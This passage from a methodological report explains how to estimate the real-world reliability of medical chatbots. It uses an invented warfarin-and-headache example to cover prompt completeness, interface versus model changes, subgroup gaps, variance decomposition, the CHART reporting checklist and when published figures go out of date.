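R(G, I) = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ.

As before, R(G, I) is the reliability in use for user group G with interface I. Each w is the share of users in G who write a given kind of prompt with I, and each s is the share of those users who get an acceptable result.

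Suppose people on warfarin write three kinds of opening prompt about a headache. A complete prompt mentions warfarin. A partial prompt leaves it out, as in "what can i take for a headache". A misleading prompt wrongly implies that the person takes no relevant medication, as in "how many ibuprofen can I take, I'm not on anything important". The numbers below are invented.

| Opening prompt | Share of users | Success rate | Successes per 100 users |
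|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 40% | 95% | 38.0 |
| Partial | 45% | 70% | 31.5 |
| Misleading | 15% | 40% | 6.0 |
| All | 100% | 75.5% | 75.5 |

Reliability in use is 75.5%, 19.5 points below the success rate for complete prompts. Partial prompts account for 11.25 points of that gap and misleading prompts for 8.25.

The company could improve either the interface or the model. Suppose a new interface would add a question about other medicines and turn half of the partial prompts into complete ones, while a new model would raise the success rate for complete prompts from 95% to 99%.

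| Version | Complete | Partial | Misleading | Reliability in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% at 95% | 45% at 70% | 15% at 40% | 75.5% |
| New interface | 62.5% at 95% | 22.5% at 70% | 15% at 40% | 81.1% |
| New model | 40% at 99% | 45% at 70% | 15% at 40% | 77.1% |
| Both | 62.5% at 99% | 22.5% at 70% | 15% at 40% | 83.6% |

The interface helps more because it raises the success rate from 70% to 95% for 22.5 users in 100. The new model adds only 4 points for the 40 users in 100 who write complete prompts. Even a model that never failed on complete prompts would bring the overall success rate to 77.5%. Making both changes gains slightly more than the two separate gains combined, because more users then write the prompts on which the new model is better. Replay studies of image generators found a similar interaction between models and prompts.

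The comparison would change if the new model were also better with partial prompts. Raising the success rate on those prompts from 70% to 82.5% would add as much as the new interface does. A model might do this by asking for missing facts on its own or by giving advice that is safe whatever those facts are.

The calculation also assumes that people who mention warfarin only when asked succeed as often as people who mention it unprompted. Those who need to be asked may know less about their medicines or read replies less carefully. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people who had answered questions also checked the chatbot's advice less. If these users succeeded 85% of the time instead of 95%, reliability with the new interface would be 78.9%. The new interface would still beat the new model if their success rate was above about 77%.

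### Where the weights and success rates come from

The weights can come from conversation logs, but measuring the success rates requires a study that follows people to their decisions. Combining the two can correct for unusually careful participants. Suppose that 60% of the people in a study write complete prompts, 30% partial ones and 10% misleading ones. With the success rates above, their joint score would be 82%. If logs show that 40% of real users write complete prompts, 45% partial ones and 15% misleading ones, reweighting gives 75.5%. This correction works only if a study participant who writes a partial prompt does about as well afterwards as a real user who writes one.

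Whoever sorts the prompts should not know how the conversations ended, because people are more likely to call a prompt misleading if they know it led to a bad result. To identify complete prompts, they can again ask whether an expert could answer from the prompt alone.

Small errors in the weights usually matter less than errors in the success rates. If 33% of prompts were complete instead of 40%, and the other 7% were partial, reliability would fall by less than 2 points. Using the model's own accuracy in place of users' success rates could cause a much larger error, because users don't always follow the reply.

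### Who the average leaves out

Suppose one in five users in the example is over 75, and these users write complete prompts 20% of the time, partial ones 40% and misleading ones 40%. Their reliability in use is 63%, compared with 78.6% for everyone else, and the average is still 75.5%. The chatbot handles each kind of prompt equally well for both groups, so a model-only test would show no difference between them.

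A change that raises the average can also widen the gap between older users and the others. The interface that asks about medicines adds 5 points for the older users and 5.8 for the others, because the older users write fewer partial prompts. The older users would gain more from a chatbot that checked false assumptions, such as the belief that warfarin isn't important.

Evaluators therefore have to report results for each group that might use the chatbot differently. The FDA treats groups of device users as distinct if their characteristics are likely to affect how they use the device, or if they perform different tasks with it. It generally recommends testing at least 15 people from each group. That is enough to discover common problems, since a mistake that one user in ten makes has a 79% chance of appearing at least once among 15 people. But it is far too few to measure reliability, because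 a success rate of 63% among 15 people has a margin of error of about 24 points either way. Reducing that to 5 points would take about 360 people.

Groups defined in advance can miss people who do badly for other reasons, so evaluators can also report a low percentile. If the tenth percentile of users' success rates is 40%, one user in ten succeeds on no more than 40% of tasks. This figure is unreliable unless each user completes many tasks. Suppose every user had the same 75.5% chance of success and did four tasks. About a quarter of them would get two or fewer right by chance, and careless evaluators would describe them as a badly served minority. With few tasks per person, researchers need a statistical model that separates lasting differences between people from luck, like the one Riedl and Weidmann fitted to the ChatBench data.

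Estimating a low percentile across tasks takes fewer answers from each person. The percentile can show, for instance, that a chatbot with a good average does very badly on one medical condition in ten.

### Separating users, tasks, prompts and interfaces

A joint score would change if researchers repeated the study with different people, problems or prompts. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains that generalizability theory is a statistical method for judging how far a score obtained under one set of conditions carries over to others the researcher would have accepted just as readily. A first study, called a G-study, estimates how much variation comes from each source. A second calculation, called a D-study, predicts how precise the average would be with more people, problems or prompts.

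The researcher needs a crossed design, in which the same users do several tasks and several users do each task. Comparing averages across users and across tasks then shows how much each varies. Each user can do just some of the tasks. In ChatBench, according to Riedl and Weidmann, around 20 people answered each question, about five alone and 15 with a chatbot, and this overlap was enough to estimate how hard the questions were.

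Prompts are harder to separate from users, because people normally write their own. A user may succeed because they wrote a good prompt or because they read the reply carefully. To distinguish these, researchers can collect opening messages from one group and randomly assign each message to people in a second group, who continue the conversation. If a message works well no matter who continues from it, the success is due to the message.

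Suppose a study with one interface finds an average success rate of 75.5%. The total variance of a single right-or-wrong result is 0.755 × 0.245, or about 0.185. The G-study might divide this variance as follows.

| Source | Variance | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 0.015 | Some people do better on every task |
| Tasks | 0.030 | Some problems are harder for everyone |
| Opening messages | 0.020 | Some messages about the same problem work better than others |
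| Everything else | 0.120 | Particular combinations of these, and chance |

With U users, T tasks, M opening messages in total and n conversations, the variance of the average is about

0.015/U + 0.030/T + 0.020/M + 0.120/n.

The margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the result.

| Users | Tasks | Opening messages | Conversations | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300, each doing all 4 tasks | 4 | 40 | 1,200 | 18 points |
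| 600, each doing all 4 tasks | 4 | 40 | 2,400 | 18 points |
| 300, each doing all 4 tasks | 4 | 160 | 1,200 | 17 points |
| 300, each doing 4 of the 20 tasks | 20 | 200 | 1,200 | 8 points |

Doubling the number of users hardly helps, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only four tasks. Spreading the same 1,200 conversations over 20 tasks more than halves the margin. Treating the results as independent would give a margin of about 2 points for any design with 1,200 conversations, which is far too small.

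The correct margin also depends on what the figure is meant to describe. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which covers the larger set of similar questions they represent. In the first design above, the margin is 5 points if the four tasks are the only ones that matter and 18 points if they stand for many others.

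It is better to report reliability separately for each interface than to average over interfaces. Users and tasks are samples from larger populations, but a company chooses its interface deliberately, so an average over several interfaces would describe a product that nobody uses. If people try both interfaces on the same set of tasks, the general difficulty of the tasks affects both scores and cancels out when the scores are compared. The difference between the scores can still depend on whether an interface suits some tasks or users better than others. The audit by Wang and colleagues compares products and APIs on the same questions, but it doesn't include users.

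### What existing studies of variance leave out

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) breaks down the uncertainty in the average scores of two model-only benchmarks. On MMLU, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the uncertainty, and the wording of the instructions for 2.7%. On AILuminate, a safety benchmark where language models judge the replies, about 73% involved the choice of judge. Adding questions does not reduce uncertainty about whether another judge would have been stricter. A user study that relies on a model to mark conversations should therefore include several judges as a further source of variation.

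Users' prompts may still matter despite the small share for wording on MMLU. Messing required all versions of a prompt to keep the same task and content, whereas users' prompts differ in the facts they contain. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (Kunievsky and Evans, 2025) has a similar limit, because its different phrasings of the same request came from translating prompts through a series of languages and back into English. It divides the variation in a model's replies into a share due to what users want, a share due to how they phrase it and a remainder. If a model understands its users, the first share should be large and the second small. Among the five Llama and Gemma models tested, larger ones generally responded more to what users wanted, although the improvement was often modest.

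This method measures consistency and not correctness, as Kunievsky and Evans point out, so a model could do well on it by giving the same wrong answer to every version. It also can't detect a fact missing from the prompt, because two people can send the same words and need different advice.

There is some direct evidence that differences between people can be large. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) studied interfaces that combine ordinary controls with an AI agent. About half of the variance in how much people used the chat came from differences between participants, which was more than came from differences between tasks. This result describes how people worked and does not measure whether they succeeded.

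Researchers can miss a problem if they calculate variance only from averages. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) reports a test of an AI judge with different judging methods and surrounding software. The combination of method and software explained 0.0% of the variance in the judge's average odds, yet it clearly affected which individual submissions received a different verdict. Similarly, a new interface could help ten beginners and confuse ten experienced users without changing the joint score. Researchers would find this only by comparing individual results or groups.

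### What a report should state

In a review of 137 studies of chatbots that gave health advice or summarised medical evidence, fewer than 40% reported key details such as the date of the queries, the number of chat sessions or the number of prompts (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025, *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*). The researchers then surveyed 531 people and consulted a panel of 48 to draw up CHART, a checklist of 12 items divided into 39 subitems.

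Authors who follow CHART state the name, version and release date of the model, and whether they used it through an API or a product. They explain where the prompts came from and who wrote them, publish the prompts and all the replies, and say whether each prompt had its own chat session. They also define what counted as a correct answer and report whether the people marking the replies knew which chatbot had written them.

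CHART is for studies that query a chatbot and evaluate its responses. It doesn't cover randomised trials or studies that follow patients over time, and Huo and colleagues recommend adding the existing guidelines for those designs. The checklist has no item on how often real users write each kind of prompt or what they do after reading the reply, and a figure for reliability in use needs both pieces of information. The table uses the invented warfarin study to show what a full statement could contain.

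| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Users | 400 adults who take warfarin, recruited through clinics |
| Task | Choosing a remedy for a headache |
| Acceptable result | A pharmacist who didn't know who had used the chatbot judged the choice suitable |
| Interface | Free phone app, logged in, with search and memory on |
| Model and dates | Model name shown in the app, 2 to 15 November 2026 |
| Prompts | 40% complete, 45% partial and 15% misleading, with success rates of 95%, 70% and 40% |
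| Reliability in use | 75.5% (margin of error from 71% to 80%) |
| Groups | 79% for people aged 75 or under (74% to 83%), 63% for people over 75 (52% to 74%) |
| Dangerous choices | 9% chose a drug that raises the risk of bleeding |
| Comparison | 70% of similar people chose suitably with their usual sources |
| Model-only score | 98% on complete prompts with free-text answers |
| Valid until | The model, the interface or the group of users changes substantially |

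The margins apply only to this task, so the statement doesn't support claims about medicines in general. Readers with other concerns can still use the numbers. A clinic that plans to help every patient write a complete prompt would look at the 95%, while a charity for older people would look at the 63%.

### When a figure expires

Published figures for medical chatbots increasingly come from old models. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, examined 11,628 records from 2023 to mid-2026. The average age of the newest model named in a study, measured at publication, grew from about four months to 18. In the typical randomised trial, the model was 21 months old. Only half of the randomised trials that named a model gave enough detail to identify the version, versus 83% of studies that compared several models.

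Randomised trials as a whole looked outdated because 62% of them tested a model family that its developer had already discontinued. Slow research doesn't seem to be the main reason, since among studies of models that developers were still updating, randomised trials used models about as recent as those in other studies, although only 22 trials fell into this group. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest that researchers choose the newest model when they register a trial, or design the trial so that they can replace the model later.

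Age alone is a crude guide to whether a figure still holds. FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026) explains a more precise rule for medical devices, based on what has changed. If a company improves the algorithm in software that detects lesions in the gut but leaves the interface alone, it needs to submit only a short summary of its human factors work. If it replaces the single-colour screen that doctors use to program an implanted pump with a touchscreen and new icons, FDA expects a new test with users, because the change affects tasks where a mistake could cause serious harm.

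This rule is hard to apply to chatbots because changing the model usually changes what users see. A new model may write longer replies, ask more questions or put the warning in a different place. So an update that a device maker could describe as a better algorithm can have the same effect as a new interface.

The formula shows which numbers need replacing when the model, interface or users change. A new model mainly affects the success rates, and the shares of complete, partial and misleading prompts may stay roughly the same until users adapt to it. A new interface can change both the shares and the success rates, and a new group of users certainly can.

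Evaluators can save the opening messages from a study and send them to each new version of the product, which costs very little. If the replies to partial prompts become less accurate, or start to put the warning below the first screen, the old success rate is no longer safe to quote. If the replies look much the same, evaluators can probably keep using the old rate, although only another study with users can confirm it. To avoid arguing about each update, they can decide in advance how large a change in the replies would lead them to withdraw the rate, and publish that threshold alongside it.
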